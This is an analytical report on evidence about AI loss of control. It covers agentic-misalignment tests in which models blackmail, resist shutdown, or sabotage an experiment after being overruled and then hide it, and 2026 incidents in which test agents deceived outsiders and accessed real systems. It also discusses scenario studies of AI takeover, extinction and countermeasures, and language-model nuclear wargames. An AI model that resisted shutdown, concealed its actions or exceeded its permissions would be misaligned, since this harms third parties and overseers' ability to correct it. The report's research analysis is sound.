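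According to Fortune (2025), the researchers wrote that they had deliberately limited the options and forced a choice between failure and harm. The 96 per cent is therefore the rate at which one model chose harm when the only alternative was failure. In a real office a model could also object or ask for help, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it would blackmail someone there.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several problems that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models. Anthropic changed its safety training and says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is evidence that training can remove a specific behaviour. But thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes a finding that Claude blackmailed in 55 per cent of cases when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent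 when it concluded that it was a test. A later model might therefore score perfectly partly because it recognises a well-known test.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures in new simulations. In one of them, a model working on a fictional research project at an AI company had objected to an experiment, and the project's leader had overruled the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. The other 11 models also interfered in some runs, but almost always told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates cannot be used to rank models or predict behaviour in ordinary use.

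The same study found models that were too obedient. GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder mislead investors about a suspicious payment. In a similar run it refused to send the misleading notice, and in another it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. An army would have similar trouble with a model that sometimes carried out unlawful orders and sometimes overrode lawful ones.

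### Survival, zeal, confusion or role-play

A drive to survive has the least support of the explanations for the shutdown results, though it is the most alarming. If models had such a drive, they should resist shutdown even after finishing the task, and resist more when threatened with deletion. Google DeepMind found neither. A survival drive also would not explain why chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete a different model, in a study reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*.

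Eagerness to finish the task fits Gemini's behavior better. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after being warned to accept shutdown, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress.

Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to ambiguity, since the prompt included instructions to solve the problems and to accept shutdown but did not rank them. This explains why clearer wording worked so well, but not why Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs after Palisade clearly told it to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task.

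Role-play probably also contributed. In a third of the runs in which Gemini did not comply, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The share rose to 89 per cent in the runs in which Gemini had been warned in advance and still did not comply. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. If so, the models were partly acting out a familiar story, but a model that did this with access to real email could still harm its victim.

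A critic replied to Google DeepMind that ruling out a survival instinct does not refute Russell's coffee argument, because the argument never required one. In the critic's view, a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is following the logic of instrumental convergence, and it obeys clear orders only because it currently gives them more weight. One of the investigators answered that the results show nothing more general than a model trying to do the job it was given.

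Thorstad adds that Palisade's test could not have harmed anyone and that, once the instructions were clear, one model out of 13 caused most of the problem. He is right that the test provides little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when shutting down would prevent a catastrophe. But the Google DeepMind investigators still see a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, and orders in war are often incomplete or contradictory.

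### Unauthorised actions on real systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar persistence outside a simulation. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people to try to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

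AISI ran the tests under unusually permissive conditions, with internet access allowed and the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. The agents had not been told to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, but other agents exceeded their limits even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI cannot say to what extent the agents believed the people they targeted were part of a fictional exercise.

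Anthropic disclosed comparable cases the same month. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models exceeded what Anthropic intended without clearly disobeying it.

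OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI identified them as the likely culprits on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on outside websites, some run by government agencies, and said that the impact was minimal.

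In one of the October cases, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The table includes the case because the police published their own account of it.

| Incident | Known harm | Time to detection | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber challenge | None found | Up to 3 days | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended all runs |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Unauthorised access to outside systems | About 3 months for the earliest case | Anthropic halted its cyber tests after reviewing old transcripts |
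| Attack on Hugging Face | Unauthorised access to outside systems | About a week for OpenAI | OpenAI moved to contain the agents |
| False police tip | A fabricated tip, which police never passed on | 72 days | Police flagged it as spam |

AISI and Anthropic took far longer to notice the unauthorised activity than to stop it. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable". Outsiders also did much to prevent harm. AISI admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

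Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside testing, in which an agent in ordinary use published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to try to change his mind. This would put the warning signs at level 2 on Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' scale, which covers isolated cases in real use. All these incidents are probably deviations in Stix and colleagues' terms, since nobody has reported damage near their threshold for a bounded loss of control.

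### What contained incidents show about permanent loss of control

The incidents support the second link in the chain, that systems can behave in ways their makers did not intend. They are much weaker evidence for the third, that people could not correct such systems. The operators owned the computers and could end the runs, and losing the test results did them little harm. A permanent loss of control would require a system that could keep operating after its owners tried to stop it, and none of these agents is known to have done so. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

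Successful containment is therefore decent evidence that the models of 2026 can be contained, but weak evidence that stronger ones can be. The list of incidents is also incomplete because it contains only those that somebody noticed. Anthropic found its earliest cases by reviewing old records, and AISI is now auditing its past tests for other incidents.

### What would differ on a military network

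AISI stresses that its test conditions do not reflect how companies offer these models to the public. But they are closer to what a military cyber unit might want, because the filters are meant to block attacks on computer systems, and such attacks are part of the unit's job. A model that may lawfully deceive and break into some targets has to tell them apart from all the others, and the tests suggest that a difficult task can lead it to deceive or break into targets that are off limits.

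Stopping the system would also be more dangerous in battle than in a test, where the evaluator loses some data. A commander who disconnects it may lose sight of incoming missiles, so even a correct alarm might lead to a long argument about whether to act on it. Staff could also mistake the system's unusual activity for an enemy intrusion and spend the first hours looking for an intruder.

An op-ed, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, proposes a practical test for defence systems. People keep control of an operation only if

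time to detect + decide + intervene + confirm < time until unacceptable harm

In AISI's case, the left side came to as much as three days and an hour, which was short enough because the maintainer had refused the code. That would be far too long for a system that could launch a weapon within minutes. Averages can hide missed deadlines. If nine interventions take 5 seconds each and a tenth takes 5 minutes, the average is about 35 seconds, which is within a one-minute deadline even though one of the ten interventions missed it.

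Eurasia Review also describes a hypothetical logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but the system had delegated some of the work to another agent, which continues to redirect shipments. Control can fail in this way without any machine resisting the order.

The military has some advantages in preventing such incidents. Armed forces can cut a network off from the internet, which would have prevented most of the 2026 incidents, and they have long experience of restricting access. Stix and colleagues class military use as high-stakes and recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires. But on a closed network, no outside maintainers or police departments can catch what the operators miss, and a misbehaving agent may be able to reach weapons.

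## Scenario studies of extinction by military means and of stopping an AI by force

The AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 did limited damage, and their operators could switch them off. Scenario studies examine far worse cases, in which an AI sets out to kill everyone or has spread across the world's computers. RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published two such studies in 2025. They found that human extinction would be very hard to cause, but that an AI that had already spread would also be very hard to stop.

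### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Vermeer describes their approach in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

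The team worked out on paper how an AI might exploit three familiar dangers. The Sociable, a technology news site, called the study a wargame, but nobody played the AI or its opponents.

Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, the team expects that some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Extinction is a very demanding standard, because a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 80 million people alive.

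The team took engineered disease more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent. The team still judged extinction by disease plausible. The AI's main obstacle would be reaching communities that cut themselves off.

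Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, even if an AI accelerated it, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The amount of these gases needed to make the planet uninhabitable weighs less than the plastic people produce each year. An AI would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors noticing.

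One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis. The team could not dismiss two of the scenarios, so it could not rule out extinction. It also concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult to carry out.

### What an AI would need

The team identified four things that an AI would need in order to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction
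- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to pursue the survivors after society had collapsed

If the AI lacked any of these, the attempt would fail. *Extinction of the human species* sets similar conditions for any catastrophe. The catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across very different environments, leave the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and overwhelm people's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

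Extinction by these routes requires all four conditions, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If there is only a 2 per cent chance that an AI could ever operate without people, the chance of extinction by these routes is 2 per cent or less. Estimating the four chances separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because the conditions are likely to occur together. An AI that is good at deceiving people, for example, is probably also good at gaining access to chemical plants. The RAND team gives no probabilities of its own, and doubts that forecasts of extinction by 2100, which often range from 0 to 10 per cent, are much use to policymakers.

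Some of the conditions may become easier to meet. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It recommends preparing now, partly by applying existing security practices properly.

RAND's condition that an AI must aim for extinction is disputable. Under instrumental convergence, an AI with some other goal might kill people to avoid shutdown or gain resources. A defender of RAND's list could reply that such an AI would have little reason to hunt down a few thousand survivors on remote islands, who could not threaten it or use much of what it needed. That reply is weaker if the AI eventually needs the islands' resources too.

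The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection. An AI that had already taken control of humanity would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could order part of the population to kill the rest, and past genocides show that this does not require advanced technology. The RAND team instead pictures an attack on people who can still isolate themselves and resist. The Observatory is right that extinction would be much easier after a takeover, but it assumes the takeover, which is the hardest part to explain.

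RAND's standard also leaves out permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Grey and Segerie (2025) count such a regime as an existential risk in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. An AI could cause either outcome without reaching every isolated community. But Grey and Segerie also consider it extremely unlikely that civilisation would collapse and never recover, which supports the RAND team's view that whether a few thousand people survive matters a great deal.

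### Means that nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would use methods its opponents cannot foresee. If so, a study of nuclear war, disease and climate change could miss the real danger. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win, but not the grandmaster's moves. Likewise, a general in 1800 could not have prepared for satellites or guided missiles.

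No scenario study can test this argument, because showing that one method would fail does not rule out methods nobody has thought of. The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with equal resources. We know that grandmasters beat beginners from countless games in which each side had the same pieces, but a grandmaster who has only a king cannot win against anybody. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and armies, and nobody knows how much intelligence the AI would need to make up for that.

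Part of the argument can be tested, however. Before an AI system attacks a test network, the defenders could list every method they expect it to use, then measure what share of its successful attacks used a method not on the list. If that share rose with each generation of AI systems, it would support Yudkowsky and Soares, and if it stayed near zero, it would count against them, at least for the systems tested. The incidents of July 2026 give them only mild support, because the agents surprised their operators by attacking real organisations but used familiar methods such as deception and hacking.

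Success on a computer network would not test the physical part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change the economy. The same applies to a new weapon. An unforeseen method might avoid all the obstacles the RAND team found in its three scenarios, but it would still have to reach every surviving community. The team's necessary conditions are therefore probably more reliable than its judgements about particular weapons.

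### Whether an AI would seek military power

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a book chapter from 2019, add military power to the means that an AI would seek whatever its final goal. Their argument has five steps:

1. An AI with unlimited goals, or with an interest in its own long-term existence, will come into conflict with its makers, with states, with other developers and with other AIs.
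2. It will improve itself to get ahead of them.
3. It will acquire the means to defeat them.
4. In its early stages, it will do better by working with an armed force than by rebelling.
5. If several AIs emerge, they will arm against each other, and a war between them could kill everyone.

The conflict in step 1 depends on the AI's goals. An AI that only wants to finish a limited task has little reason to dominate the world. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that such an AI would either have little influence or lose to a more ambitious one. But conflict does not always lead to force. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which rational agents trade as long as they gain more from trade than they would from force. An AI that relied on people for electricity and chips would have a lot to gain from trade, but less once it could supply itself.

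Self-improvement may be less attractive to an AI than step 2 assumes. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved successors, for much the same reasons that people have to fear AI. Turchin and Denkenberger recognise that an AI testing an improved copy of itself might be unable to switch the copy off. Salib concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, but does not claim that it is impossible. An AI that feared its rivals more than its successors might still take the risk, and its owners might improve it without asking.

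Step 3 is a weaker claim than the chapter's title suggests, because Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly, as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, together with a strategy for using them. An AI that erased a rival's hard drives would meet this definition. They also mention Yampolskiy's objection that an AI building its own arsenal would attract attention and would more likely seize existing weapons.

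Cyberattacks may be the easiest option for an AI, but publicly known ones have rarely decided a conflict. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, says they have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, mostly because experts are scarce, and he expects AI to ease that shortage. A decisive cyberattack by an AI therefore has little precedent but is becoming more plausible.

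The alliance in step 4 is the most original part of the argument. An AI that rebelled early would have to escape while improving itself, and its makers would be among its enemies. If it worked with its owners instead, it would have fewer enemies, and the owners could help if its self-improvement stalled. Turchin and Denkenberger think armed forces would be the owners most interested in giving an AI power over the outside world. The AI could turn on them after they had won together. Such an alliance would give the AI two things on RAND's list, control of physical systems and human help, without much need for deception.

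The evidence for this step is mixed. In the 1940s, armed forces took up promising research on nuclear energy, rockets and computers and greatly accelerated it. In 2026, however, private companies built the leading AI systems, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a developer may refuse some military uses. Nobody has reported that any agent in the 2026 incidents sought a military ally, but the argument does not require this. If cooperation speeds up development, cooperative projects will tend to win even if no AI plans it. But this gives no reason to expect an AI to betray its owners later. An AI that fully shared their goals would have no motive to do so, though Turchin and Denkenberger warn that the owners might still use it to seek world domination.

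Step 5 depends on how soon after one another the AIs appear. If 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times within a year, Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the second would follow the first by about eight hours. But they admit that most existing teams are not working on general AI, and with ten teams the average gap would be about a month. If the first AI could build a decisive lead in that time, there would be no war between equals. Two AIs with similar goals might also merge or cooperate, although each would have to verify the other's intentions, and either could present fake source code.

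The argument reasonably describes how an arms race could turn out, but it does not justify the chapter's claim that an AI "must" become a military one. For that claim to be justified, every step would have to hold for nearly any AI, and steps 1 and 2 probably do not.

### Options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines how the United States might stop an AI that was already beyond control. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, that it threatens a catastrophe, and that it might be able to survive without human maintenance. He chose options that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

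| Option | Expected effect | Collateral damage | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Might damage electronics and power grids, but very uncertain | Massive damage to infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Probably not viable |
| Shutting down the internet | Would slow or contain the AI without removing it | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services | Partial shutdown conceivable, complete shutdown infeasible |
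| Self-copying programs that use up computing power | Might starve the AI of resources | Might be impossible to switch off afterwards | Speculative |
| Specialised AI that hunts the escaped AI | Might remove it from infected computers | Less destructive, but the hunter might also escape control | Speculative |

An electromagnetic pulse of this kind comes from a nuclear explosion in space. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded, so it might leave the AI's computers working while blacking out the towns around them. Nobody can find out how well it would work without doing it. Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. These would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

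The pulse would also have to damage the AI more than it harmed people, who would need electricity and communications to keep fighting it. Today's AI systems depend entirely on data centres, whereas people can survive without electricity, though many would die. An AI with shielded robots and backup copies might recover sooner than its opponents. The pulse is therefore most likely to work against an AI that still needs the ordinary power grid, but people could often stop such an AI by cutting power to particular data centres.

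Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch. The United States could try to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but it would need control of most of the largest network operators, many of them abroad. It could instead target the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in allied countries. But many computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

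According to Vermeer, physically disconnecting the whole internet would take too long to be useful. There are more than 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Disabling the busiest sites would slow the AI down, but people would then have to remove it from the world's computers without using the internet to coordinate.

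Vermeer thinks using a specialised AI to hunt the escaped one is more likely to work than the other options, although nobody has built one for this purpose. Its main problem is that tight human control might restrict it too much to beat an unrestricted opponent. However, its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the escaped AI would have to steal computing power from many machines. In a combined response, he suggests using the hunter first, then shutting down the internet to stop the escaped AI from spreading again, and keeping the pulse as the last resort.

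### Whether such an AI could be halted

Vermeer's study supports the claim that nobody could reliably halt a capable AI after it had spread around the world. It does not show whether people could stop a general AI earlier, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres and isolating networks. He also left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He considered only what the United States could do quickly and alone, which excludes cooperation that governments could arrange in advance, though he thinks this would make faster and less destructive responses possible.

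The chance of stopping an AI therefore depends heavily on how soon people notice its escape. OpenAI took about a week to identify its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face. If an AI doubled its number of copies every 12 hours, one copy would become more than 16,000 in a week. A large model would probably spread more slowly, because it needs many specialised chips, and most of those are in data centres whose owners could look for it.

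An AI system does not have to be superintelligent to be hard to remove. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* reports a warning by Dubber and Lazar about military AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks from start to finish. Such agents could copy themselves, spread their work over many computers and store their data in several places. An armed force might want these features to stop an enemy from deleting its agents, but the same features would make the agents harder for the force itself to recall.

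Scenario studies can also identify defences that do not depend on finding every copy of an AI. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to protect critical infrastructure against attacks by a superintelligence. If this worked, it would also protect against a state or company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. RAND's extinction study recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on greenhouse gases, and better pandemic surveillance. These measures would be worthwhile even if the chance of an AI attack were very small, so governments do not need a precise probability to justify them.

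Vermeer concludes that prevention is essential because there may be no effective remedy. But in Scientific American he argued against shutting down AI development as a precaution, since people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Both positions can hold only if less drastic prevention, such as safety research, is enough, and neither scenario study tests whether it is.

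A technically sound plan would still need somebody to order it in time. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise four times with participants playing senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. An exercise like this can expose disagreements about who should act and when, but it can't show whether a shutdown would work.

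The decision would be even harder if the AI were working for a state, as Turchin and Denkenberger expect. A government that relied on the AI for its defence might refuse to switch it off, even after other countries had concluded that it was out of control.

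## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

Nobody can observe how a language model would behave in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries, or asked them to advise real ones, and recorded how often they escalate (raise the intensity or scope of the conflict). *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulated crises, whereas *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers counted and what they told the models.

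### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of the same language model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each model could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another language model then described the consequences. The models were not told that this was a simulation. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

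The team scored each game by the severity of the countries' actions. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. The countries tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons.

Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research showing that wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. One proposed explanation is that software leaves out considerations that are hard to quantify, such as the moral weight of killing. Their own experiment had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. The models it tested are from 2023 and long out of date.

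The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts by giving both the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive. The game had no nuclear options, and none of the later experiments described here included human players, so these experiments don't show whether models are quicker than experts to use nuclear weapons.

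### A tournament between three models

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns, with six games between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better nuclear forces and the other a larger army.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an action and chose one to take. The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing the other's choice.

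The models chose from 30 actions, described in words. Payne gave each action a value, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A tactical nuclear strike, which is a limited strike on a military target, had a value of 450. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which made the action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games.

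The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The table shows how often each model beat the other two, and how often it reached each nuclear level as a share of the 14 times it led a country. A game that a model played against itself counts twice in these shares.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above (threat to destroy cities) | Reached 1,000 (full nuclear war) |
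|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. It did so by the fourth turn of a game in which players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. The paper's main text and appendix make clear that these were accidents, although some of its footnotes describe them as deliberate choices.

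Claude never went beyond threatening cities, but it was the most skilful at deception. When little was at stake, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. When the stakes were higher, it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced.

### No concessions

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of decisions. Payne suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models predicted any concession would ruin their reputation.

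The game's design offers a simpler explanation. Since territory went to the more forceful side, a model trying to win had little reason to concede. Several scenarios also included warnings against conceding, such as one that allies would defect if the country backed down. A model that acted on this warning would have refused to concede even if it had no general bias against compromise. Human players under the same rules might also have refused.

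Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included mere warnings. For actions at 450 or above, the main text gives 18 per cent, but an appendix counts 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent. Payne concludes that nuclear threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. To show that the threats themselves made things worse, he would also need to report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military moves.

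### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached 450 or above in only one of the six times it led a country, and it lost every game against another model. When it played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. With a deadline, it reached 450 or above in all eight games and won six of them. Its median peak rose from 175, which stands for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900.

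In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini then predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, citing its record of not following through on threats. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered tactical strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war.

The reversal is unlikely to be due to luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been randomly distributed among its 12 games against other models, the chance of all six being in games with deadlines would have been about 3 per cent. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Their prompts described an imminent nuclear attack, the overthrow of the government, a military standoff, or a winner-take-all contest for minerals. The games without deadlines were about alliances and the balance of power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

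Either way, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the calmer games would have badly misjudged it. To learn how a model behaves in an emergency, an armed force has to include simulated emergencies in its tests.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

The paper's most quoted figure, 95 per cent, refers to two different results. In 95 per cent of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Also in 95 per cent of games, or 20 out of 21, at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Neither result means full nuclear war, which the models started in three games at most.

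The label is not quite accurate, because two of the actions above 450 are only threats. At 850 a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. According to Payne, a state made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three different games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent.

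Some of the nuclear use may also have been accidental. The step below 450 is a nuclear threat, so the smallest possible accident would turn it into a strike. The paper counts accidents when it reports full nuclear war, and it probably does the same at lower levels. In 20 of 21 games that rewarded escalation, at least one side used nuclear weapons, perhaps by accident, or threatened to destroy cities.

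### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and Scale AI, which has developed military decision systems based on language models. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, of which 76 are about escalation and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In one scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The team turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers.

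For each escalation prompt, the model recommended one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers, compared with 40 per cent if they had picked at random. Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, and Claude never did.

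The country affected the models' answers more than the pressure in the scenario did. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and just under 10 per cent for the United States. GLM chose a nuclear option for North Korea 55 per cent of the time. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some countries rely more on nuclear threats than others. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

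Gemini advised against escalation more often than any other model, but it also advised against cooperating on arms control 69 per cent of the time. All the models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

The most worrying result for anyone who wants advice is that all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. To see what this means for a single answer, suppose that a model gives its usual answer with the same probability p on every prompt. The chance of getting that answer five times in a row is then p⁵, so

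p⁵ = 0.43, which gives p ≈ 0.84

An officer who asked once would get an unusual answer about one time in six. Gemini, the most consistent model, would give its usual answer 94 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek, the least consistent, would do so 76 per cent of the time.

However, the models must have been very consistent on some prompts and much less consistent than 84 per cent on others. If consistency had been uniform, at least four of the five answers would have agreed on about 82 per cent of prompts, but they did so on only 67 per cent. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all.

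Some of this variation depends on the settings. The team shuffled the options each time, though this seems to have had little effect on the escalation answers. They also ran the models at a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. An operator could reduce the randomness, but the model might then repeat a bad recommendation every time. Consistency also does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

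### Why the two studies look so different

Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers, but in the tournament it reached 450 or above in 9 of the 14 times it led a country.

| | Payne's tournament | Jensen and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Recommend one action |
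| Countries | Two invented rivals | Nine real nuclear-armed states |
| Options | 30, of which 10 are nuclear | 5, of which 2 are nuclear |
| Pressure | An opponent who may escalate, and often a deadline | At most two or three added sentences |
| Headline figure | Share of games that ever reached 450 or above | Share of answers that chose a nuclear option |

The headline figures measure different things. A game counts towards the 95 per cent if either side reaches 450 even once. The average game had about 16 turns, and therefore about 31 decisions. If each decision had only a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

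1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

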